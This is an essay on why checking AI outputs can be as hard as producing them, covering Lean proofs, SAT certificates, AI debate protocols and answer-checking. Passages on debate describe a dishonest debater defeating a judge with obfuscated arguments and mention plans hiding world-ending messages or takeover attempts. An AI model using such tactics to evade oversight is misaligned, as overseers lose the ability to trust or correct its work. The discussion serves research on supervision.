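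Some of the manuscripts failed an earlier requirement, that their intended judges be able to check them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The author also asked ChatGPT, which called at least one of the prominent results a serious hallucination. That doesn't settle the matter, because somebody also has to assess a model's verdict on a proof.

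The difficulty is older than AI. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that after years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the proof as a whole, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

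A reasoning trace, the working that a language model writes before it answers, can be useful evidence of how the model reached its answer. For example, one task in SWE-bench Verified has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter was perhaps added around version 4.1 of Django, the software being modified. The OpenAI auditors took this as a sign that the model had seen Django's release notes in training. But the trace does not show that the code is correct. A judge would have to check the reasoning step by step to establish that, and if every step held up, it would not matter whether the model had actually reached its answer that way.

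### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The formal statement corresponds to the input x, the formal proof to the certificate w, and Lean's checking program to V. If Lean accepts a proof that has no gaps and adds no axioms, the formal statement follows from the standard axioms, unless the checking program has a fault. Of the three substitutes, a Lean proof comes closest to a certificate in the sense of NP.

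Lean certifies only the formal statement, so somebody still has to check that it matches the intended claim. Suppose someone wants to prove that 8,671 is a semiprime but forgets to require that the factors be prime, and writes "there are whole numbers p and q, both greater than 1, with p × q = 8,671". Lean will accept 13 and 667 as a proof, but 667 is 23 × 29, so 8,671 is not a semiprime.

People can also mistake a formal proof for a check of the written proof that accompanies it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and released a written proof together with Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two differ. In one lemma, for example, the written proof bounds the derivatives of one function using four further derivatives of another.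 The Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues explain how this can happen with a much simpler claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a written proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof with the correct factorization. An AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it will tend to repair or replace a faulty argument, because Lean does not check whether the code follows the original text.

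They also argue that translating faithfully from mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That result applies to a procedure that must handle every possible text. In their two examples from the Navier–Stokes proof, they established the discrepancies by slow manual comparison, and ChatGPT described the same ones in just over three minutes each.

How much the mismatch matters depends on the claim. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. So the code is good evidence that the theorem is true. But it doesn't guarantee that a particular lemma in the paper is correct, which a mathematician needs to know before building on it. Some researchers now state this limit. *Quantitative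 global regularity for Navier--Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) includes a note that its Lean proof follows the written one at some steps and differs from it at others.

The gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning is easier to manage, because statements are much shorter than proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that turns research papers into Lean code. The system receives the target statements in a separate file, so it does not choose what it has to prove. From two papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős, it produced proofs of seven target theorems, containing 302 lemmas and theorems in total. To learn what the system has proved, a reader can compare the seven targets and the definitions they use with the papers, and let Lean check the rest. The reader still has to be able to read formal mathematics, or trust someone who can.

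### Demanding a certificate

A judge does not have to accept an output that arrives without a certificate. In the debate over the halting example, one commenter pointed out that the program's producer had never supported the claim that it halts, and that a judge can keep her job easy by sending back any program whose proof is too hard for her. Christiano's "try again" asks for an output that is obviously good. Asking for a clear certificate improves on this because the output itself can be obscure.

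The policy keeps out bad work if the certificate is sound. It helps much less if the judge demands a test suite or an explanation, because a capable producer can supply weak tests or more polished text. Nor does the policy make the certificate easy to produce. Anyone who gets 8,633 by multiplying 89 and 97 already has the factors, but a language model or human programmer who writes a program does not thereby have a proof that the program works.

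Producing a certificate can take little extra time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify it. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each with a machine-checkable formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). But in the much larger October release, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI plans to add more formalisations.

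Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Holding back the others until they had formal proofs would have delayed more than half of the main results, and if Sutherland is right, most of those are correct or fixable. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his area. He thought seven were noteworthy, and only one of the seven had a formal proof, according to Infobae. If he had insisted on certificates, he would have set aside the other six.

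In pure mathematics that loss is tolerable because a theorem can usually wait, but in other fields the wait may defeat the purpose. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". Anyone can propose it in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. A judge who accepts no diet without that evidence avoids bad advice but also goes without good advice for years.

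Sometimes a certificate exists but the producer has good reason to keep it secret. The owner of an RSA encryption key publishes the product of two large primes and keeps the primes secret, because anyone who knew them could work out the private key. She could prove that the product is a semiprime by revealing the primes, but then the key would no longer be secure. A zero-knowledge proof can convince a judge that a certificate exists without revealing it. This works only for precisely stated claims, and many requests to AI systems don't supply one. Even a precise claim, such as the claim that a large formula is unsatisfiable, may have no known short certificate, so a judge who insists on one may have to reject a correct claim.

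## Claims that an output has no flaw or is the best

Suppose an AI system has written a sorting program and a reviewer suspects a bug. She can prove it with a single list that the program sorts incorrectly, because anyone can run the program on that list and check the result. No single list can prove that the program has no bug, because that claim covers all lists. "There is a flaw" is an existence claim with the flaw as its certificate, while "there is no flaw" is a universal claim. With a limit on the length of the lists and on the running time, "is this program correct?" belongs to coNP, where only a "no" answer is guaranteed to have a short certificate.

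The definition of NP guarantees easy checking only for claims that something exists. People often ask universal questions about an AI system's work, such as whether code withstands every attack or whether a plan is better than every alternative.

### Refuting a formula

Adding the four missing clauses to the earlier formula F gives a formula with all eight sign patterns of x₁, x₂ and x₃, so every assignment makes one clause false.

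| Assignment | Clause that it makes false |
|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ |
| (0,0,1) | x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ |
| (0,1,0) | x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ |
| (0,1,1) | x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ |
| (1,0,0) | ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ |
| (1,0,1) | ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ |
| (1,1,0) | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ |
| (1,1,1) | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ |

Showing row by row that no assignment satisfies this formula takes all eight rows, and for n variables it takes 2ⁿ.

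Another way to refute a formula is resolution, which takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and merges them without that variable. From x₁∨x₂∨x₃ and x₁∨x₂∨¬x₃ we get x₁∨x₂, because whichever value x₃ takes, x₁ or x₂ has to make one of the two clauses true. Four merges remove x₃, two more remove x₂, and a last one turns x₁ and ¬x₁ into a contradiction. Seven merges are hardly less work than checking eight rows. But if these eight clauses are part of a formula with 300 variables, the same seven merges refute it, while the table would have 2³⁰⁰ rows.

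Some unsatisfiable formulas have short certificates of unsatisfiability. If some proof method supplied one for every unsatisfiable formula, NP would equal coNP, which few researchers expect. P ≠ NP would not rule this out, because refutations might always be short and still be hard to find.

### A 200-terabyte certificate

The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer to whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5). Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

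They turned both cases into formulas, with a variable for each number to record its group and two clauses for each triple to keep its three numbers from all being in the same group. The two formulas are almost the same size, with 18,930 and 18,944 clauses. The smaller one is satisfiable. Its certificate is a split of 7,824 numbers, which fits into a kilobyte at one bit per number, and a computer can check it in a second. For the larger one, a cluster with 800 processor cores ran for about two days and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times the size of the split. Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct the proof.

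The proof is still tiny compared with a full table, which would have about 10²³⁵⁵ rows, but checking it was no easier than finding it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run, in which solving the problem took 508 CPU days (days of work by one processor). Converting the proof to a suitable format took another 871, and checking it with a program that had been proved correct took 2,608 more. The check saved no work, but it made the result more trustworthy, because a solver is a complicated program that may contain bugs. Even so, the result answers Graham's question only if the formula expresses that question correctly.

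None of this proves that a short argument is impossible, but unless someone finds one, anyone who wants to confirm the claim has to check the long proof or trust someone who has.

### Claims to be the best

The travelling salesman problem is to find a short round trip, or tour, through a set of cities. A tour of length at most k is itself a certificate that such a tour exists, because anyone can add up the distances. The claim that no shorter tour exists is about all the other tours, and with 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them. Solvers can often prove that a particular tour is optimal without trying all the others, but nobody knows a kind of certificate of optimality that is short for every set of cities.

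The same asymmetry appears in the problem of dividing the numbers from 1 to m into five classes, with m as large as possible, so that no class contains two different numbers together with their sum. According to *Schur Number Five* (2017), the conjecture since the 1950s had been that 196 was the maximum. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) refutes it by presenting a division of the numbers up to 207. A computer can check this division without repeating the search, by going through the 10,609 pairs of different numbers whose sum is at most 207. The check doesn't show that 207 is the maximum.

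A slightly different version of the puzzle, which also forbids putting a number and its double in the same class, does have a proven maximum of 160. The proof in *Schur Number Five* takes up more than two petabytes, and *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) reports that verifying it takes about 36 CPU years.

A judge can often avoid claims that an output is the best by asking for one that is good enough. If she would accept any tour under 1,000 kilometres, the question is again whether such a tour exists, and finding one settles it. The same goes for a user who wants code that runs a given test at least twice as fast as before. This doesn't work for flaws, because a program with fewer security holes may still let an attacker in.

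### More quantifiers

Some claims about outputs need several alternating quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists"). *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* gives the example of checking whether a program correctly carries out a reduction for every input of n bits. A reduction converts each input of one problem into an input of another with the same answer. If both problems have a fast yes-or-no test, a single wrongly converted input is a certificate of error, and checking correctness is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in coNP.

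Checking gets harder if the two problems are in NP. Suppose the program turns a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. A critic can prove that the original is satisfiable by giving an assignment, but may have no short proof that the new formula is unsatisfiable. So even a real flaw can lack a known short certificate. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* proves that correctness in this case has the form "for every … there exists …", one level above coNP.

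Deciding whether any correct program of a given size exists takes another quantifier. Checking is therefore easier than producing in this setting if the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are all different, as most complexity theorists believe. This helps the judge little, because checking is already infeasible in the worst case.

A claim that a first move wins a board game needs even more quantifiers. The move wins if for every reply there is an answer such that for every further reply there is another answer, and so on to the end of the game. If the number of moves is at most polynomial in the size of the board, deciding whether such a claim is true is in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One commenter under Wentworth's post applied these classes to supervision, suggesting that checking that a plan contains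 no hidden, world-ending message resembles a coNP question, while recognising the opening moves of an attempt at world takeover may be closer to PSPACE. The comparison is loose because world takeover, unlike a board game, has no written rules.

Without limits on inputs and running time, some questions have no algorithm at all. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, then no algorithm decides correctly for every program whether it has the property. The proof is short for the property "sorts every list correctly":

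1. Take any program P, and write a program Q that receives a list, runs P to the end, ignores the result and then sorts the list by a standard method.
2. If P halts, Q sorts every list correctly. If P runs forever, Q never returns anything.
3. An algorithm that could tell which programs sort correctly could therefore tell, by examining Q, whether P halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every P.

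Like the undecidability of the halting problem, the theorem does not rule out analyzing any particular program. Some people cite it to argue that nobody can ever verify an AI system's code, and others cite P ≠ NP to argue that anybody can. Both make the mistake of drawing a conclusion about a particular input from a statement about all inputs.

### Whether finding flaws is enough

In his exchange with Wentworth, Christiano accepted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem. But he said that in practice it is quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. He argued that this is what matters for delegation, because AI systems will help people oversee other AI systems. He challenged Wentworth to produce software with a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm once somebody has pointed it out.

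Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure C code. He also said that juries hear each lawyer explain what is wrong with the other's case and are still notoriously unreliable. Another commenter doubted that juries go wrong mainly for this reason.

For software, Christiano's argument is the stronger one. A critic who claims to have found a security hole can usually supply an attack that exploits it, and the judge can run the attack on an isolated copy. The attack works as a certificate even if she doesn't understand the code. His claim is less convincing for a research plan, where the critic may have only an argument, which the judge has to assess herself.

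A different reader objected that the judge needs grounds to trust the statement "this is doing exactly what you want". Fixing one problem after another as an AI system reports them does not provide those grounds, however long it goes on. The reader added that repairs can conflict. For example, it is trivial to design a medical test with no false positives, or one with no false negatives, but much harder to avoid both. Christiano had already left the discussion. Someone else proposed separating two claims and thought both were likely true: that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and that finding a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is noteworthy. This seems right, and it means that Christiano's point about reported flaws does not answer the objection about unreported ones.

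A critic's failure to find a flaw is still evidence that there is none. Suppose half of all programs have a serious flaw, and a critic that never raises false alarms catches 90% of the flawed ones. If the critic reports nothing, the chance that the program is flawed falls from 50% to about 9%. If the critic catches only half of the flawed programs, the chance falls to about 33%. The judge therefore needs to know how often the critic misses flaws, which she cannot learn from the flaws it reports. She can estimate this rate by planting flaws, but only for the kinds she has thought of. Running the same critic a thousand times doesn't help with a kind of flaw that it always misses.

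Commenters under Leike's post had a similar argument about ciphers. One thought there was "basically no question" that recognising a good cipher is easier than creating one. Another guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth as much work as learning to recognise good ciphers, for example by discovering the kinds of attack that a cipher must withstand. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure. The second commenter thought that if people could recognise a secure cipher, finding one would be trivial compared with all the previous effort.

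The one-tenth is a guess, but the logic is sound. A working attack is a certificate that a cipher is insecure, but proving that no feasible attack exists means ruling out every algorithm an attacker might run. Such a proof for a family of ciphers with ever longer keys would also prove that P ≠ NP. This is because a key is a short certificate that an attacker can test on a known message, so if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find one that fits. The evidence that AES is secure is a long record of failed attacks by determined experts. That is a good reason to use it, but a program that an AI system has just written has no such record.

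### Debate in place of a certificate

If a critic were certain to find any flaw that exists in an output, its failure to find one would prove that there is none. Debate, a proposal for supervising AI, builds on this idea. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests training two AI systems to argue for competing answers before a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one wins.

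"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate before a judge where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never goes through all possible destinations. But if Alice doesn't name the best one, Bob can win by naming a better one, so with perfect play she has to start with the best.

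Irving and colleagues analyse debate mathematically by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. Such a judge can settle questions in NP after a single statement from one debater, and each further turn for an opponent adds a quantifier. With polynomially many turns, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play leads to the right answer. A claim that a formula is unsatisfiable needs only one reply, in which the opponent tries to name a satisfying assignment. If a perfect debater cannot name one, none exists.

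Counting primes shows how a longer debate works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The judge asks her to split the total, and she gives 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Bob says that the second figure is wrong. She splits it into 6 up to 74 and 5 from 75 on, and Bob again objects to the second. After six splits, Alice must claim that 99 is prime, and the judge, who has only had to check sums so far, sees that it is 9 × 11. For all numbers of up to 1,000 digits, about 3,300 splits would be enough.

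The judge may not have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and the two values it depends on. For a computation with a million elementary steps, that comes to 23 bits.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody knows how to compute the exact number of primes with up to 1,000 digits, so a real Alice could not give the true total, and a real Bob could not tell which half of a false total to dispute. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies. Their proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they leave the question of where that is true to experiments.

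### Debaters with limited computing power

The claim fails in some cases. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which Alice says that a large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test showing that the number is composite, so he knows that she is wrong about at least one interval. But he would have to factor the number to find out which. If he picks an interval at random, he will probably pick one that contains no factor and lose. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in earlier debate experiments.

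*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced an earlier protocol that avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob then points to one faulty step, and a human judges only that step. The honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest side's is unlimited. The number of human judgements does not depend on the argument's length, but if people's judgements vary, it grows with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to those judgements.

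The protocol requires an argument that people could check in full, given enough time, and debaters that can accurately predict human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judges are wrong about some questions. The first requirement is the difficult one for a claim that an output has no flaw, because such an argument is the certificate that the judge was missing, and someone still has to produce it even though the protocol saves the judge from reading it.

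In the newer prover–estimator debate protocol, Alice doesn't have to write everything out. She divides her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses a part on which she thinks he is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice scores only if she is right about the direction of his error. Suppose she has hidden one false part among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The part she chooses is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a false part the same way in the next round, it is off by only 1 percentage point.

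The main theorem is that an honest Bob can match Alice on average with not much more computing power than she has. It does not guarantee the right verdict on every question, and it covers only questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that people could in principle check in full. The first version of the theorem was wrong because of a faulty definition, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

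The definition concerned stability, which an honest Alice needs in order to win. An argument is stable if small errors about its parts lead to only small errors about its conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority verdict survives even if a sixth of all studies are worthless. "None of these ten parts has a flaw" is as unstable as a claim about ten parts can be, because a 1% chance of a flaw in each can add up to a 10% chance of a flaw somewhere. If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it to be safe, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims, where every step matters, and debate the rest.

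Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that two AI systems will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful. They propose an interactive proof with a single AI system, in which the judge spot-checks a few of the human judgements behind the result. This works if the result is robust, meaning that changing a small share of those judgements would not change it. But their motivating example, a long contract in which every passage must be correct, is not robust, because one bad passage changes the verdict. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. In a contract with 1,000 passages, though, changing about one in 2,000 of all the answers is still enough to overturn the majority on one passage, so the judge would need roughly as many checks as there are passages.

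Human error makes spot checks harder still. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions an AI system about its answer and sometimes makes mistakes when checking the replies. In one example, a conference organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule and rejects it as soon as one check fails. If the schedule violates ten of 100 requirements, 25 checks give her a 95% chance of noticing. If it violates only one, she needs 95 checks for the same chance. But if she wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of her checks, she has about a 62% chance of rejecting a perfect schedule during those 95 checks.

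## Confusing finding, deciding and checking

Spot-checking a finished conference schedule is a different task from deciding whether any workable schedule exists, and both differ from drawing one up. Arguments about supervision often refer to all of these as "solving" or "verifying". At least five tasks go by those names. For the formula F, which four of the eight assignments satisfy, they are:

| Task | What it means for F |
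|---|---|
| Deciding | Say whether any assignment satisfies F |
| Finding | Produce an assignment that satisfies F |
| Checking a candidate | Say whether (1,0,1) satisfies F |
| Picking from a list | Say which of (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) satisfies F, knowing that exactly one does |
| Inventing an instance | Choose (1,0,1) first, then write a formula that it satisfies |

P versus NP is about deciding and checking, but people mostly use AI systems to find things. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, notes that considering only yes-or-no problems simplifies the theory, but that in practice we want more than one bit of information. A theorem about one of the five tasks applies to another only if someone has shown how to turn the first task into the second.

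### Building a solution from yes-or-no answers

Suppose a machine correctly determines whether any given formula is satisfiable, but never outputs a satisfying assignment. Four questions to the machine are enough to find one for F.

| Question | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Is F satisfiable? | yes | A solution exists |
| Is F satisfiable with x₁ = 1? | yes | Keep x₁ = 1 |
| Is F satisfiable with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1? | no | Set x₂ = 0 |
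| Is F satisfiable with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1? | yes | Keep x₃ = 1 |

The third answer is no because, with x₁ and x₂ both 1, the clause ¬x₁∨¬x₂∨x₃ requires x₃ = 1 and the clause ¬x₁∨¬x₂∨¬x₃ requires x₃ = 0. Asking separately about x₂ = 0 is unnecessary because the second answer already established that one of the two values works. The result is (1,0,1).

This procedure is called self-reduction because each question is about a smaller formula of the same kind. It takes n + 1 questions for n variables, so a satisfiable formula with 300 variables would take 301 questions. Bellare and Goldwasser (1992), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, note that the same is possible for every NP-complete problem and any kind of certificate. For these problems, a fast way to decide whether a solution exists would also give a fast way to find one.

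Self-reduction works even if the judge does not trust the machine. If it answers that a formula is satisfiable, she can ask the remaining questions and check the resulting assignment, so she will catch a false "yes". But she cannot catch a false "no" this way, because the procedure starts only after a "yes".

### When deciding does not lead to finding

Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena (2004), in *PRIMES is in P*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a number is prime or composite. Its answer "composite" does not come with a factor. An older and less reliable test shows how this is possible. If p is an odd prime, then 2^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, although neither 7 nor 13 has appeared in the calculation. (The older test misses some composite numbers, such as 341.)

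As far as anyone knows, a machine that answers only "is this number composite?" helps little with factoring. A machine that answers "does N have a factor between 2 and k?" would be enough. For 91, the answer is yes for k = 9, no for k = 5, yes for k = 7 and no for k = 6, so the smallest factor is 7. A composite number with 1,000 digits has a factor of at most 500 digits, and repeatedly halving the range would find the smallest one in about 1,660 questions. But nobody has published a fast way to answer this question on an ordinary computer. Whether deciding leads to finding therefore depends on which question the machine can answer.

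In some problems, called total search problems, every input has a solution, so there is no need to decide whether one exists. For example, every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation, but that fact does not help anyone find it.

Another example is the Nash equilibrium in game theory, a choice of strategy for each player, possibly involving chance, such that no player can do better by changing only her own. In the equilibrium of rock–paper–scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium. In a two-player game, checking a proposed equilibrium takes little more than comparing each player's expected payoff with what she would get from each other move. Finding one appears to be hard in general, and is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a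 solution.

*Relativized NP search problems and propositional proof systems* explains that one can classify total search problems by the principle that guarantees a solution. One example is the pigeonhole principle, which is that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. A function that turns 257-bit strings into 256-bit strings must therefore give two inputs the same output. Anyone can check such a pair by computing the function twice, but designers of cryptographic hash functions rely on nobody being able to find one.

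The usual analogy does not fit the problem of finding an equilibrium of a game. An equilibrium is easy to check and appears hard to find, but no one has shown that P ≠ NP makes finding one hard. If finding one were NP-hard, an equilibrium of a suitable game could serve as a short certificate that a formula is unsatisfiable, and NP would equal coNP, which few researchers expect.

Many requests to AI systems, like the request for a program that halts, are also total, meaning that a valid output always exists. Telling the user that one exists therefore doesn't help them.

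### Knowing the answer without being able to prove it

The gap between deciding and finding for compositeness can be removed by changing what counts as a certificate. If the judge runs the 2004 algorithm herself, the empty string is enough, as in Kosoy's argument about proof systems. Bellare and Goldwasser showed that NP contains a stronger example if EE ≠ NEE, an analogue of P ≠ NP for algorithms that may take 2^(c·2ⁿ) steps. Whichever kind of certificate one chooses for that problem, a machine that only decides it is not enough to find certificates in polynomial time.

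The assumption is unproven, and they left open whether P ≠ NP would suffice. The problem they construct is artificial, and it cannot be NP-complete, because self-reduction works for every NP-complete problem.

Bellare and Goldwasser had a natural candidate, the problem of deciding whether a number x is a square modulo N, meaning that some y² leaves remainder x when divided by N. For instance, 30 is a square modulo 91 because 11² = 121 = 91 + 30, so 11 is a certificate. Suppose a machine can always decide whether x is a square modulo N but has no other special ability. They knew of no general way for it to convince a sceptic that the answer is yes, even over many questions and replies. All known methods required the machine to be able to factor N, except in some cases, such as when N has a fixed number of prime factors.

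If the same is true of AI systems that have the right answer, a system's failure to provide a certificate is only weak evidence that its answer is wrong.

### Inventing a problem with a known solution

The clause x₁∨x₂∨x₃ is one of eight that use each of these three variables once, negated or not. The assignment (1,0,1) makes seven of the eight true, and joining any of those seven with "and" gives a formula that it satisfies. The method also works for 300 variables. A computer can pick an assignment at random, write clauses and discard those the assignment makes false, and within a second it has a formula and a solution. Someone who receives only the formula has to search for a solution. In the halting and semiprime examples, "generate" means producing a problem together with its solution.

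Cryptography depends on this asymmetry. A University of Cambridge lecture gives the example of the RSA function, which raises a number to a power and keeps the remainder after division by a product of two primes. It is easy to compute and, most experts believe, hard to undo without knowing the primes. The lecture adds that proving that any such one-way function exists would also prove P ≠ NP.

Teachers and benchmark designers sometimes start from an answer and write a question for it. They can then mark a student's or a model's work by comparing it with that answer. This doesn't show that marking is easy in general, because a judge of new research has no answer key.

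### A checker is not a generator

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to produce correct answers with a checker. The method draws outputs at random from the set S of possible outputs and checks each one until one passes. If A is the set of correct outputs, each draw succeeds with probability |A|/|S|, so the method takes |S|/|A| draws on average. The paper defines S as all outputs of finite length, but nobody can draw uniformly from an infinite set, so the method also needs a limit on length.

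For F, S contains eight assignments and A contains four, so the average is two draws. For a formula with 300 variables and a million solutions, the average is 2³⁰⁰/10⁶, or about 2 × 10⁸⁴ draws. At a billion draws a second, that would take more than 10⁶⁷ years, even though each check is almost instant. By contrast, finding an odd number takes only two draws on average, however large the numbers are.

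Combining a language model with a checker can work well because the model doesn't guess at random. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers, a checker scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and the checker makes no errors, the chance of getting a correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, 300 answers give a 95% chance. If p is one in a million, they give a 0.03% chance. The checker is the same in both cases, but it can only select a correct answer if the model has produced one.

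When good answers are rare, a checker also has to be far more accurate. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and one in 1,000 incorrect ones. About 91% of the answers it accepts are correct if p = 1%, but only about 0.1% are if p is one in a million. A judge who tested her checker on easy requests may therefore be badly misled when she uses it to select answers to hard ones.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that generating a string can be hard even when checking it is easy. Their proof uses a version of the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose weights from a list that add up to exactly a given total. For the weights 3, 5, 9 and 14 and a total of 17, the string 1001 means "take the 3 and the 14". Checking a string takes only addition, but producing a correct one is NP-hard, even for an algorithm that can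 use a language model that gives every string a nonzero probability.

They also show that a "process verifier", which checks whether the beginning of an output can be continued into an acceptable one, can make generation much easier. Suppose the only acceptable output is a string of D zeros, and the model generates each digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Drawing complete strings until one passes takes D·2^D calls to the model on average. With a process verifier, one can redraw each digit until it passes, which takes 2D calls on average. For D = 20, the two figures are 20,971,520 and 40.

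A process verifier does much more than check a candidate, so this result doesn't show that a good checker turns a weak generator into a strong one. In the knapsack example, the verifier has to determine after the first digit whether some choice of the remaining weights adds up to the remaining total, which is itself a knapsack question. It is the same kind of machine as the one that decided whether F is satisfiable with x₁ = 1, and for an NP-complete problem a fast and perfect one exists only if P = NP. Botta and colleagues assume a perfect process verifier in their theory and train an imperfect one for their experiments. The trained verifier still helped a code model write test cases for Python functions, especially when the model could erase its last few tokens (short pieces of text it writes one at a time) and try again.

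### Picking the right answer from a list

Chandak and colleagues define four oracles, imaginary machines that each perform one task without error, to distinguish what different tests of language models measure. The discrimination oracle picks the correct answer from a list, and the verification oracle determines whether a given answer is correct. The generation oracle produces a correct answer, and the matching oracle determines whether an answer is equivalent to a reference answer.

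A verification oracle can replace a discrimination oracle by checking every option. A discrimination oracle can't replace a verification oracle, because it relies on a guarantee that one of the options is correct. A student who knows that three of four options are wrong can choose the fourth without understanding it. She can't use elimination if she is shown a single answer and asked whether it is right.

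Sometimes a model can even choose the right answer without knowing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice benchmarks from the options alone. It was right 83% of the time on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten, it reached 41%, while random guessing would give 10%. On GoldenSwag, it reached 93%, even though its designers had tried to remove questions with this kind of weakness.

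The model must have picked up on differences in how right and wrong options are written. The problem may be worse when language models write the wrong options. MMLU-Pro, for instance, extends an older benchmark, MMLU, with extra options from GPT-4 Turbo. On MMLU, which has four options, the trained model scored only 39%, against 25% for guessing. The results show that a high score on a multiple-choice test is poor evidence that a model can either produce answers or check them. As Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show that other models use such shortcuts when they can see the question.

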